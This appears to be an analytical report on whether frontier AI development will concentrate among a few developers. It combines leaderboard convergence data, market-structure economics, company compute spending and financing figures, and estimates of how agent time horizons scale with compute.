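*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) analyses ratings from LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53%, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth fell by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. Against a model 100 points behind, the leader should win about 64% of the votes. Developers also tended to improve most in the categories where they were furthest behind. Each additional 10 points of gap in a category was associated with 4.8 points more improvement in the developer's next release.

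The rating scale has no ceiling, so the scale itself did not force these gaps to shrink. However, people voting on chat answers may stop noticing improvements long before agents run out of harder work. The developers near the top have also been raising their budgets. The ratings therefore show that many companies can produce a good chatbot, but they are weak evidence of whether a developer with a constant budget can keep up on long tasks.

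### Good enough, or ever longer

Which half of the projection matters depends on what people want from the models. More data on training will not settle the question, because both halves come from the same assumptions. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers. One checks an agent's code after every few hours of work and wants each stretch to be right, so this engineer will eventually have little reason to pay for the leader's model. The other wants to hand over ever longer projects and will always have a reason to pay for it.

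In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel (2026) suspects that many users resemble the first engineer. Raffel draws a comparison with the Boeing 747, which was a side project while Boeing concentrated on supersonic airliners. Some sixty years later, airliners still look much like the 747, because halving the time of an Atlantic crossing was not worth the cost. Raffel also retells a programmer's account of asking Anthropic's Fable to fix a small display bug. The model built a framework for taking screenshots before it changed two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with the right tools would have done better.

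This argument is persuasive for simple jobs, but models are not yet "good enough" for demanding work. When Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's tasks in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of an employee. A smaller developer cannot yet catch up on such work by reaching the threshold, because the leaders have not reached it either.

Customers' choices partly support each side. Raman and colleagues studied traffic on OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models, and found that models within 150 points of the LM Arena leader handled 70% of the traffic they could match to ratings. So most users want something close to the best. But usage also spread across more companies. The effective number of developers, a count that gives more weight to those with larger shares, rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

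Smaller developers' chances of catching up also depend on whether long projects can be divided up. If a manager or a harness can split an eight-month project into one-hour tasks, agents that complete them almost perfectly may be enough, and the leader's longer horizon adds little. The longer horizon still matters if the difficulty lies in keeping the whole project coherent, because many reliable one-hour agents do not replace one that can work for months.

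A model can also be dangerous because it passes a threshold of ability. One that can reliably guide a novice through making a biological weapon is dangerous however far it trails the leader's model. Gundlach and colleagues call the time before such abilities spread a "governance window", when regulators have only a few large organisations to deal with. In the projection, the fixed-budget developer takes about 1.8 times as long as the leader to reach any given level, counting from March 2023. If a dangerous ability required 80% success on 40-hour tasks, the leader would have it after 6.4 years and the fixed-budget developer after 11.7, a window of just over five years. At the faster rate of horizon growth seen since 2024, both would reach that level sooner and the window would be shorter.

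## The case that a few near-equals remain

The number of companies that can keep raising their budgets every year depends on what customers and investors will pay. The economic argument for a few near-equals is that the market is big enough to support more than one frontier developer but not many, because frontier development costs so much.

### How many developers the market can pay for

To stay at the frontier, a developer has to pay for experiments, failed runs, the final training run and the data centres behind them. It can recover these fixed costs only from what customers pay beyond the cost of serving them. Let V be the yearly operating profit that the whole market offers, before anyone has paid to stay at the frontier, and let F be the yearly cost of staying there. If N equal developers share the market, each earns V/N, and each can continue only if that covers F. Therefore

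N ≤ V/F

Take some invented figures. If V is $100 billion and F is $20 billion, five developers can survive, and a sixth would push all six into losses. Now suppose that V doubles every year while F triples:

| Year | V (invented, $bn) | F (invented, $bn) | V/F | Developers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 1 | 200 | 60 | 3.3 | 3 |
| 2 | 400 | 180 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 3 | 800 | 540 | 1.5 | 1 |
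| 4 | 1,600 | 1,620 | 0.99 | 0 |

By year 4 the market is sixteen times its starting size but still too small to support even one developer. In practice F would stop tripling before then, because the last remaining developer would have no competitor to outspend. If V grew faster than F, the market would have room for new developers.

Price competition shrinks V itself. In the Cournot model, a standard model of competition, each developer chooses how much capacity to offer, and the price settles at the level where customers buy all the capacity offered. If customers spend a total of S a year whatever the price, each of N equal developers has revenue of S/N and keeps a fraction 1/N of it as operating profit, so it earns S/N². Each must earn at least F to survive, so at most √(S/F) developers can remain. With S at an invented $400 billion and F at $20 billion, four developers survive on $25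 billion each, but five would earn only $16 billion each, which is less than F. For twice as many developers to survive, S would have to quadruple.

In this model, the developers' combined profit is 50% of revenue with two developers, 10% with ten and 4% with 25. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses the same benchmark and finds that most of the change occurs in the move from a monopoly to a small oligopoly, so the entry of a second and third developer greatly reduces the first one's profit.

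Competition can also be much stronger than this. If two developers offer identical models and each has enough chips to serve everyone, each gains by undercutting the other, so the price falls to the cost of running the model. V is then zero and neither developer recovers F, so only one can stay in the market.

### Why a bigger market need not hold more developers

AI developers choose F when they decide how much to spend on a better model, though this report has so far treated it as given. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton called such costs endogenous, meaning that competition among firms determines their size. A salt producer needs a plant of a certain size, so a larger market has room for more plants. But where firms compete by spending on quality or advertising, a larger market makes each improvement in quality worth more, so existing firms spend more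 and newcomers have to match them. Sutton compared food and drink industries across six countries and found that those with little advertising tended to be less concentrated in larger markets, while those that advertised heavily stayed concentrated even in the largest ones.

A few lines of algebra show how the market's size drops out. Suppose a model of quality u costs F = a·u^β, so that 1% more quality costs β% more. In Sutton's version of Cournot competition, a developer with quality u facing N − 1 rivals with quality v earns

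S × [1 − 1/(1/(N−1) + u/v)]²

which is S/N² when all are equal. Each developer raises its quality until another dollar of spending brings back only a dollar. When all are equal, that happens at βF = 2S(N−1)²/N³. Entry continues until profit just covers cost, at F = S/N². Dividing the first equation by the second gives

(N − 1)²/N = β/2

S has cancelled. If the market doubles, every developer spends twice as much and the number of developers stays the same.

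The number of developers the market has room for depends on β, which measures how quickly quality becomes expensive. With β at 1, there is room for exactly two. If quality means the time horizon, β is the inverse of the exponent that links the horizon to compute. An exponent of 0.15, which follows from pretraining loss, gives a β of 6.7 and room for five developers. Attributing the whole historical trend to effective compute implies an exponent of 0.49, which gives a β of about 2 and room for only two developers. These counts are illustrations, because they assume that customers value an agent in proportion to its horizon and that all the money goes on compute. They still suggest that the market holds fewer developers when the horizon responds more to spending.

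Real developers are also less alike than the ones in these formulas. *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress*, an essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objects to counting firms as if they were interchangeable, because companies innovate to become different. It argues that innovation creates market structure, whereas older theories held that the number of firms determines how a market behaves. Sutton would have agreed that the number of firms is an outcome. But the objection weakens the simple count V/F, because a developer whose model is best at one kind of work can charge more for it, and one whose parent company has large profits elsewhere can stay when V/F implies it should leave.

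### The natural-monopoly argument

An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly. If developing a model costs F, running it costs c per task, and customers want Q tasks, one developer can serve them all for F + cQ, while two developers together spend 2F + cQ. The second F pays for a model much like the first, and this duplication becomes more wasteful as F grows relative to the cost of running the model.

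Vipra and Korinek add several other advantages of size. One general model can be sold for many uses, which spreads its fixed cost. The first company to arrive can gain users and data before others have a product, and specialised chips and skilled researchers are scarce. They expected stiff competition among models behind the frontier but worried about the top of the market. They recommended, among other things, that regulators keep that part of the market contestable, so that a new company can enter if the incumbent overcharges.

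Three years later the frontier still has several developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026) counts five at the frontier of compute in late 2025. Its median estimates put OpenAI narrowly ahead of Google DeepMind, which could have had the computing capacity of anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta's AI laboratory was probably not the leader, Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI, and SpaceXAI was probably fifth.

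Moving first has not kept OpenAI ahead in revenue either. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracks revenue run rates, which are recent revenues extrapolated to a full year. Anthropic had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025, but its run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion that year and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. OpenAI's was just over $40 billion in August.

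None of this refutes the natural-monopoly argument, because investors can keep more developers going than customers would. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites press reports of an audited statement that puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, or about $2.60 for each dollar of revenue. While the best-known company spends that much more than it takes in, the current number of developers doesn't show how many the market can support.

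A shortage of computing power has probably helped as well. A developer with no spare chips gains nothing by cutting its price, since it could not serve the extra customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) estimated that the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing by a factor of three to four a year, and demand by a factor of around ten. While demand grows this much faster than supply, developers with very similar models can all keep healthy margins.

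### What the frontier costs in 2026

Becoming a frontier developer costs more than the price of one large training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development. Most of that $5 billion went to experiments and to runs that never became products, rather than to the final training runs of models it released.

Budgets have since grown several times over. You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. More detail comes from the S-1, the prospectus that American companies file before selling shares to the public. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, takes from it revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the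 year, and $11.6 billion for the second quarter alone. Compute cost $5.6 billion in that quarter, out of a half-year total that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. Subtracting the second quarter from the half-year totals gives the first:

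| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue ($bn) | Compute ($bn) | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 3.3 | $1.40 |
| Second | 11.6 | 5.6 | $2.10 |
| Third | 16.8 | nearly 10 | about $1.70 |

The last column was about 67 cents at the end of 2025. Revenue then grew faster than compute for two quarters, but compute grew faster in the third.

The half-year figures also allow a rough test of the entry model. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion, which leaves $13.9 billion as Anthropic's share of V. Its adjusted operating income was $1.62 billion, so research and everything else cost about $12.3 billion. If its share of V had been 12% smaller, Anthropic would have made no adjusted profit. Kahn also reports that computing and infrastructure for research cost $9.7 billion. That is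 more than EconoTimes reports for all compute, so it probably includes other research costs. Either way, Anthropic spent far more on building models than on running them for customers.

OpenAI is spending on a similar scale and losing more. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company is on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, well above forecasts, and another $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI told investors in February to expect a long-term compute bill of around $600 billion, and the figure in its July presentation was $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

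So far V has kept pace. You and Bye calculate that the two companies' combined run rate more than quadrupled in 2025 and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. The companies' compute spending grows three- to fourfold a year. Even Anthropic's 45% revenue growth in the third quarter would be more than fourfold if it continued for a year. The squeeze in the invented table has not begun, but it would begin quickly if revenue growth fell to twofold a year while spending kept growing at its current rate.

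### Who keeps the rivals going

Anthropic's yearly compute bill of about $40 billion is large for a young company but small next to its backers' budgets. In October 2026 Fortune reported planned capital spending for the year of about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Much of that money buys data centres that the companies rent out or use for other products. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to frontier developers. Several companies could therefore each fund a frontier developer if they decided the existing ones charged too much.

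Cloud companies also have reasons to fund more than one developer. They earn money from any developer that rents their machines, and they would lose bargaining power if only one were left. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, sell it computing power, buy its models and compete with it. Broadcom, a chip company, may provide up to $42 billion in financing, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case in August and concluded that lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

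But these backers can withdraw support. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its business from what it buys. Partly to depend less on these suppliers, it has begun to lease chips for dedicated data centres that other companies will operate.

Customers give rivals some protection by avoiding reliance on one supplier. Anthropic does this when it buys chips, and spent years building software that moves its work between Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's processors, to save money and avoid being tied to any one company. A bank or software company that builds its products on AI models has the same reason to keep two developers in business. It can do so cheaply, because about 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from enterprise customers who pay for what they use, and many can leave with little or no notice. It is unclear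 how much extra they would pay to keep a weaker second supplier in business.

State backing could sustain a developer that customers and private investors would not. A government that regards frontier AI as essential to its security may fund a national developer whatever V/F is. Security rules can also divide the market. If American agencies refuse Chinese models and Chinese agencies refuse American ones, each country has its own V, and each may support at least one developer that would have lost in a single world market. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, argues more generally that judgements about concentration depend heavily on where one draws the market's boundary.

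No backer can sustain current growth for long, though. If Anthropic's compute bill quadrupled each year from $40 billion, it would reach $160 billion in late 2027 and $640 billion a year later, nearly three times Amazon's capital budget for 2026. Epoch AI projects over $1 trillion of capital spending by the big technology companies in 2027, which might support several developers at $160 billion each but hardly two at $640 billion. The comparison is rough, because a data centre built in one year is used for several. Still, two more years of such growth would force some developers out or make all of them slow down.

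### Longer waits for each scale-up

Construction may slow developers before money does. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to its lead time, the wait between planning a project and deploying the resulting model. A developer can rent up to $30 million of computing power almost at once. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes around half a year, and building a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. Building a very large data centre and its power plant, for $10 billion to $30 billion, takes two to three years. A $300 billion investment would need new chip factories, which take four to five years.

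Longer lead times also slow investment decisions. Investors seldom commit a thousand times the previous sum at once. They pay for a tenfold increase and see what the new model earns before deciding on the next, so each decision takes longer to reach than the last. The trend at the time implied a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI calculated that it would slip to about 2035.

Larger expansions take longer to build, which tends to keep the leading developers close together. A leader that needs a new chip factory may wait four or five years for its next large increase in compute. A rival a tenth of its size needs only a data centre and a power plant, which it can finish in two or three years, so it gains ground in the meantime. The leader can offset this by reserving chips early. Because the same few factories supply everyone, the rival then has to wait as well.

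The slowdown has not yet shown up in spending. Epoch AI used a growth rate of 2.2-fold a year for OpenAI, which has since risen to threefold. Epoch AI had allowed that lead times might lengthen less than it expected, and xAI had already built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Developers have also adapted by signing contracts years ahead. Forlini reports that Anthropic has agreed to buy $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity that becomes available only between 2028 and 2031. Early contracts shorten the wait but commit a developer to costs long before it knows its revenue.

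### What a bust would do

Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments run from Forlini's $542 billion to Mowshowitz's roughly $800 billion, depending on which leases and options one counts. Tully's total is $630 billion, of which Anthropic must pay 70%, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers were under contract for about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash on hand at $131 billion, and the Associated Press reported that its November share offering was worth about $81 billion. Part of that went to existing investors, who also sold stock under the terms of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

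Fixed commitments make a fall in demand much more dangerous. In the invented market, where V is $100 billion and F is $20 billion, all five developers survive if V halves and they can halve their spending too, but if contracts hold F at $20 billion, V/F drops to 2.5 and only two survive.

People were worried about an AI bust in late November 2026. Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal on two weeks of "dramatic stock-market gyrations" and on fears that a contraction in AI investment could cripple economic growth. The Information also reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates at the time, which suggests that the shortage of computing power was easing. If so, developers are losing one of their protections against a price war.

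The survivors would not necessarily have the best models. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026, Brookings Institution) warns that a bust like those of the railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the panic of 1893, J. P. Morgan and other financiers reorganised bankrupt American railways into a few large systems. In AI, the most likely buyers are the cloud companies. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* notes that their wealth lets them bear short-term losses. Google could keep funding DeepMind from its advertising profits, but OpenAI, which expects to use up $85 billion in two years, would need new money when raising it would be hardest.

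A crash would also make chips and data centres cheap, which would lower F for anyone who still has cash. Past infrastructure booms spread their benefits partly because later companies could use what the bankrupt ones had built. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that this is unlikely to happen again, because the owners of AI infrastructure are well placed to keep the gains. It adds, however, that open-weight models could outlast their makers and serve as a base for newcomers. Cloud companies would already own most of the cheap chips, so a newcomer would still have to rent them from a competitor.

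## How much training compute a longer horizon takes

The estimates of 0.15 and 0.49 for the exponent linking time horizon to compute are both indirect, since 0.15 comes from pretraining loss and 0.49 from the historical trend. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the exponent at 0.454, using language models that differ in size but share the same methods.

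This exponent is the compute elasticity of the horizon, the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. It can't be inferred from the historical trend alone, because compute and methods both improved and the trend doesn't separate their effects. Kwa and colleagues note that the compute behind the leading language models grew at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and early 2025. Over the same period the horizon grew 3,300-fold. If compute caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be 0.88. If the elasticity is 0.454, the extra compute multiplied the horizon by only 65, and better methods multiplied it by another 50.

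### From compute growth to horizon growth

Whitfill and colleagues start with two equations. The first makes the horizon Y depend on effective compute:

Y = F(A·C)

C is training compute and A is a multiplier for better methods. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−φ) · E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. A positive φ means ideas get harder to find, so each percentage improvement takes more experiments than the one before. Economists have long used this form for research in general.

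The next step turns both equations into growth rates. These are logarithmic, so they add where growth factors multiply. The first equation becomes

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ is the elasticity. Dividing the second equation by A shows that methods grow at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^φ. While experiment compute grows steadily, this rate settles down. If methods improved too fast, A^φ would outgrow E^λ and progress would slow, and if they improved too slowly, progress would speed up. The balance is at

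growth of A = (λ/φ) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues calculate that half of any imbalance disappears within months, because compute grows so quickly. Finally, they treat training and experiments as fixed shares of a developer's total R&D compute, R. Both then grow at the same rate as R, and

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/φ) × growth of R

An earlier estimate for OpenAI puts λ/φ at about 0.95. With γ at 0.454, 1% more R&D compute then lengthens the horizon by about 0.89%, roughly half through larger training runs and half through better methods. This fits OpenAI's record well, since the company's R&D compute and its models' horizons rose at nearly the same slope on a logarithmic chart. Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed the compute figures for 2018 to 2025 from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, guessing at chips and prices where they had to.

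Since both lines were straight, the elasticity γ must have stayed constant, which means F is a power law. The main result is therefore that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. If a developer's R&D compute grew twofold a year instead of fourfold, its logarithmic growth rate would halve, and its horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

### What the result depends on

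The strongest assumption is that experiments are the only input to better methods, so researchers, whether human or AI, never hold progress up. Whitfill and colleagues chose this partly to keep the algebra simple, and they acknowledge that it rules out a software-only feedback loop, in which AI improves AI without more chips. This point is disputed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that if experiments and insight need each other, such a loop would run only until it ran short of compute. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of how strongly they depend on each other. Recent events make the assumption look less safe than it did in 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because AI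 helps with the research.

Accounting for human researchers changes the result only slightly. An appendix adds them to the second equation with a weight of about two-thirds. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year while compute growth halves, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

Fixed shares for training and experiments matter more. If the two grow at different rates, the formula for horizon growth gains an error term, which is γ times

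(E's share − (λ/φ) × C's share) × (growth of C − growth of E)

The term vanishes if either bracket is zero, and Whitfill and colleagues think both conditions are plausible. But elsewhere in the paper they put training at a tenth of R&D compute, which makes the first bracket about 0.8. The result therefore depends on training and experiment compute growing at similar rates. A developer that shifted its chips from experiments to one very large training run would at first get a longer horizon than the formula predicts, but its methods would later improve more slowly.

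### The test on Llama and Qwen

If the horizon is a power law in effective compute, models built with the same methods should fall on a straight line on a plot of log horizon against log training compute. Models built with a different set of methods should fall on a parallel line. Whitfill and colleagues looked for this pattern in two 2024 model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family comes in several sizes, with little change in data or technique between sizes.

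They ran METR's own tasks on the Llama models, but less carefully than METR usually does, and they advise giving those results less weight. They imputed other horizons from scores on other benchmarks. The fit uses 30 data points, each pairing one model with one benchmark. It gives every family and benchmark its own starting level but uses the same slope for all of them. That slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for the starting levels (the partial R-squared).

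The points flatten somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same body of text. A small model trained on that much text reaches a higher loss than a better balanced model would with the same compute. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used a standard formula, which predicts loss from a model's size and the amount of training text, to calculate the least compute that could have reached each model's loss. When they plotted the horizon against that figure, the R-squared rose to 0.949.

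These figures are high, but a straight line explains most of the variation in almost any steadily rising curve. The 30 points also count the same few models several times. Whitfill and colleagues describe the evidence as two scale-ups with some sign of flattening, and do not regard it as decisive. The evidence also bears only on the first equation, because a constant elasticity is compatible with many accounts of where better methods come from.

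The elasticity of 0.454 within a model family is three times what the derivation from pretraining loss gives. Better tools and new training techniques might explain why horizons have grown faster over the years than the fall in loss would predict, but they cannot explain a steep slope within a family whose members share them. Either the imputed horizons exaggerate the slope, or the mistakes that ruin long tasks fall by a larger proportion than loss does. The derivation assumes that errors fall only in proportion to loss, which looks like its weakest step.

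Neither family was trained with the heavy reinforcement learning on agent tasks that newer models get. Kwa and colleagues suggested in 2025 that such training might lengthen horizons more per unit of compute than pretraining does, so the 0.454 figure is best read as the return on making a 2024-style model bigger.

The elasticity can also be used to estimate how fast methods improve. Dividing the horizon's growth rate by γ gives the growth rate of effective compute, and subtracting the growth rate of training compute leaves the growth due to better methods. Whitfill and colleagues estimated this at about 3.5-fold a year, in line with earlier estimates based on loss. Their 95% confidence interval runs from roughly twofold to 37-fold, so the agreement may be partly luck.

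### The forecasts and the trend since

Whitfill and colleagues studied how a slowdown in compute growth would affect horizons. They used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that spending would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards and that chips would improve at their historical pace. Under these assumptions, compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028, then more slowly.

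Agents with a one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the one-month horizon is delayed by seven years. Longer horizons and stricter success rates are delayed more because developers reach them later, after more time in the slow period. If the elasticity falls as compute grows, the delays are longer, and the one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two.

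Kwa and colleagues had expected a milder effect because they thought developers short of compute would put more into better algorithms and make up part of the loss. In the Whitfill model, developers can't make up the loss this way, because better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute.

The forecast without a slowdown already looks too slow. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in early 2026, and a working month of about 167 hours is 3.8 doublings away. If the horizon now grows tenfold a year, it doubles every 3.6 months, a little faster than METR's estimate of about four months. One-month tasks would then come within reach in spring 2027, about two years earlier than that forecast. This is little evidence about the effect of a slowdown, since compute growth has not slowed yet. But a slowdown in 2028 might come too late to delay one-month agents, and would instead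 delay agents for year-long projects.

The faster pace fits less well with the rule that horizons grow in proportion to compute. Based on OpenAI's record, a horizon that grows tenfold a year should require R&D compute to grow about tenfold a year too. Compute at Anthropic and OpenAI is growing only four- to sixfold a year, even with cheaper hardware.

Something besides compute has changed, and the change could fit the first equation in two ways. If the elasticity is still 0.454, a tenfold gain takes about 160 times the effective compute. With training compute growing fivefold a year, methods would have to improve 32-fold a year, nine times the earlier estimate. If methods are still improving 3.5-fold a year, the elasticity must have risen to about 0.8. Reinforcement learning could have caused either change, depending on whether one counts it as a better method or a better use for compute.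 The distinction matters a lot for a rival with fewer chips, because it can copy a better method but would still have to pay for the compute.

### What a compute gap is worth

If γ is 0.454, ten times the training compute with the same methods multiplies the horizon by 10^0.454, or about 2.8. To double the horizon through compute alone, a developer needs 2^(1/0.454), or about 4.6, times as much. That increase would add about eight months to a project's lead time under Epoch AI's rule that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year.

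Going from a 12-hour horizon to a one-month horizon would take about 330 times the compute if methods stayed the same. No developer would rely on compute alone, since methods improve in the meantime. Three years of improvement at 3.5-fold a year would supply a factor of 43, leaving a factor of about eight to come from extra compute.

The same arithmetic gives the position of a rival that knows everything the leader knows but has fewer chips. The lag is the rival's shortfall in doublings multiplied by the time the leader takes per doubling:

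| Rival's training compute | Rival's horizon | Rival's horizon if the leader's is 12 hours | Lag at a 7-month doubling | Lag at a 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the leader's | 73% | 8.8 hours | 3.2 months | 1.6 months |
| A tenth | 35% | 4.2 hours | 10.6 months | 5.4 months |
| A hundredth | 12% | 1.5 hours | 21 months | 11 months |

These lags are small for such large gaps in compute. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's chips would be less than a year behind at the recent pace. METR's measurements could hardly detect a gap between near-peers. A rival with half the compute has a 27% shorter horizon, and when METR corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026, its estimates for some recent models fell by up to 20%. The 95% interval Cotra quotes for Opus 4.6 covers as wide a range of horizons as a 260-fold difference in compute would produce.

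The last column depends on why progress sped up. The lag in months is the time the leader needs to multiply its effective compute by the size of the gap. If effective compute grows 160-fold a year because methods have improved sharply and everyone has them, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute is 5.4 months behind. If the elasticity has risen to 0.8 instead, effective compute grows only about 18-fold a year, and the same rival is nearly ten months behind, with 16% of the leader's horizon. On present evidence, five to ten months is a fair range for a well-informed rival with a tenth of the compute.

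Under the second equation, a developer with less compute that learned nothing from others would also have worse methods, because it would run fewer experiments. Its horizon would then follow the exponent of 0.89 for R&D compute. With a tenth of the leader's compute, it would have 13% of the leader's horizon, compared with 35% for a well-informed developer. If horizons double every 3.6 months, its lag would be 10.6 months instead of 5.4.

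### If the curve has another shape

All these conversions use a power law, and the evidence for it covers about four orders of magnitude of compute in two families of older models. Other curves could fit the past data about as well but give different estimates for longer horizons.

Whitfill and colleagues tried letting the elasticity change with compute, as γ = b·C^ρ. The best fit had a negative ρ, so the elasticity falls as compute grows. The R-squared rose from 0.949 to 0.972, a modest gain for an extra parameter, but a negative ρ makes the total gain from compute finite. The horizon therefore approaches a ceiling, which makes it a "meek" metric instead of a "mighty" one.

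If elasticity falls as compute grows, rivals' horizons become a larger share of the leader's, but each further doubling takes a larger multiple of compute for every developer. Suppose, for illustration, that the elasticity is 0.454 at the leader's present compute and falls by a fifth with every tenfold increase. The leader's horizon then cannot exceed about 108 times its present length. A rival that always has a tenth of the leader's compute has 31% of the leader's horizon today, 47% once both have 100 times as much effective compute, and 62% once they have 10,000 times as much. At those same three points, the leader must multiply its compute by 5.2, 15 and 102 to double its horizon again.

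At the other extreme, the horizon might become unlimited at some finite amount of compute. Kwa and colleagues point out that an artificial general intelligence would have an infinite horizon, meaning it could complete tasks of any length that a person could. Suppose the next doubling takes 4.6 times the compute, and each later one takes 10% fewer orders of magnitude than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 6.6 orders of magnitude, an increase of about four million times. On this curve, the gap between developers widens near the limit and then disappears. When the leader needs ten times its current compute to reach the limit, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute has about 1% of the leader's horizon. Once the rival increases its own compute a hundredfold, its horizon is unlimited too.

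Many older forecasts used a cruder version of the same idea, a threshold of training compute. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report estimated when artificial general intelligence would arrive from the compute it would take to train a human brain, counting better algorithms as extra compute. Its median estimate was 2050. Later forecasting models of this kind replaced the single threshold with a range of effective compute, from the amount needed to automate 20% of tasks to the amount needed to automate all of them. If agents cannot manage month-long projects until training compute passes some such threshold, a developer with a small lead in compute could for a time be the only one with agents that can.

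The table compares these shapes for a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute and the same methods. It uses the illustrative numbers above for falling elasticity and for the unlimited horizon.

| Shape | Rival's horizon | Compute for the next doubling | Do rivals stay close? | Can they afford the next step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant elasticity, 0.454 | 35% of the leader's | 4.6 times, every time | Yes, if their budgets grow as fast as the leader's | Only if budgets keep multiplying |
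| Falling elasticity | 31% now, 47% after a hundredfold increase | 5.2 times now, 15 times then | Yes, and closer over time | Fewer can each time, and in the end perhaps nobody |
| Steeper exponent, 0.8 | 16% | 2.4 times | Less so, in hours and probably in months | More of them can, but so can the leader |
| Jump at a compute threshold | Equal, or far shorter | Little gain before the threshold, then a large one | Only if they are on the same side of it | Only if they can pay for the whole jump |
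| Unlimited at finite compute | 40% now, 1% just before the limit | 4.6 times, then 4.0, then 3.4 | No, until they reach the limit too | Each step is cheaper, but the whole way takes four million times the compute |

The rival's lag in months does not depend on the shape. At any moment the rival has the effective compute, and therefore the horizon, that the leader had some months earlier. If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, as the old seven-month trend implies, a tenfold gap is a lag of between ten and eleven months in every row. The shape determines how much the leader can do in those months that the rival cannot. If a threshold lies between their horizons, ten months could be long enough to take a market or find many security holes.

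The lag would change if the curve's shape altered how much developers spend. On the falling curve, a leader that must pay 15 times as much for its next doubling may well stop there, and rivals would then catch up as fast as hardware gets cheaper and methods spread. With a steeper exponent, the leader gets more for each dollar and so has a strong reason to spend faster.

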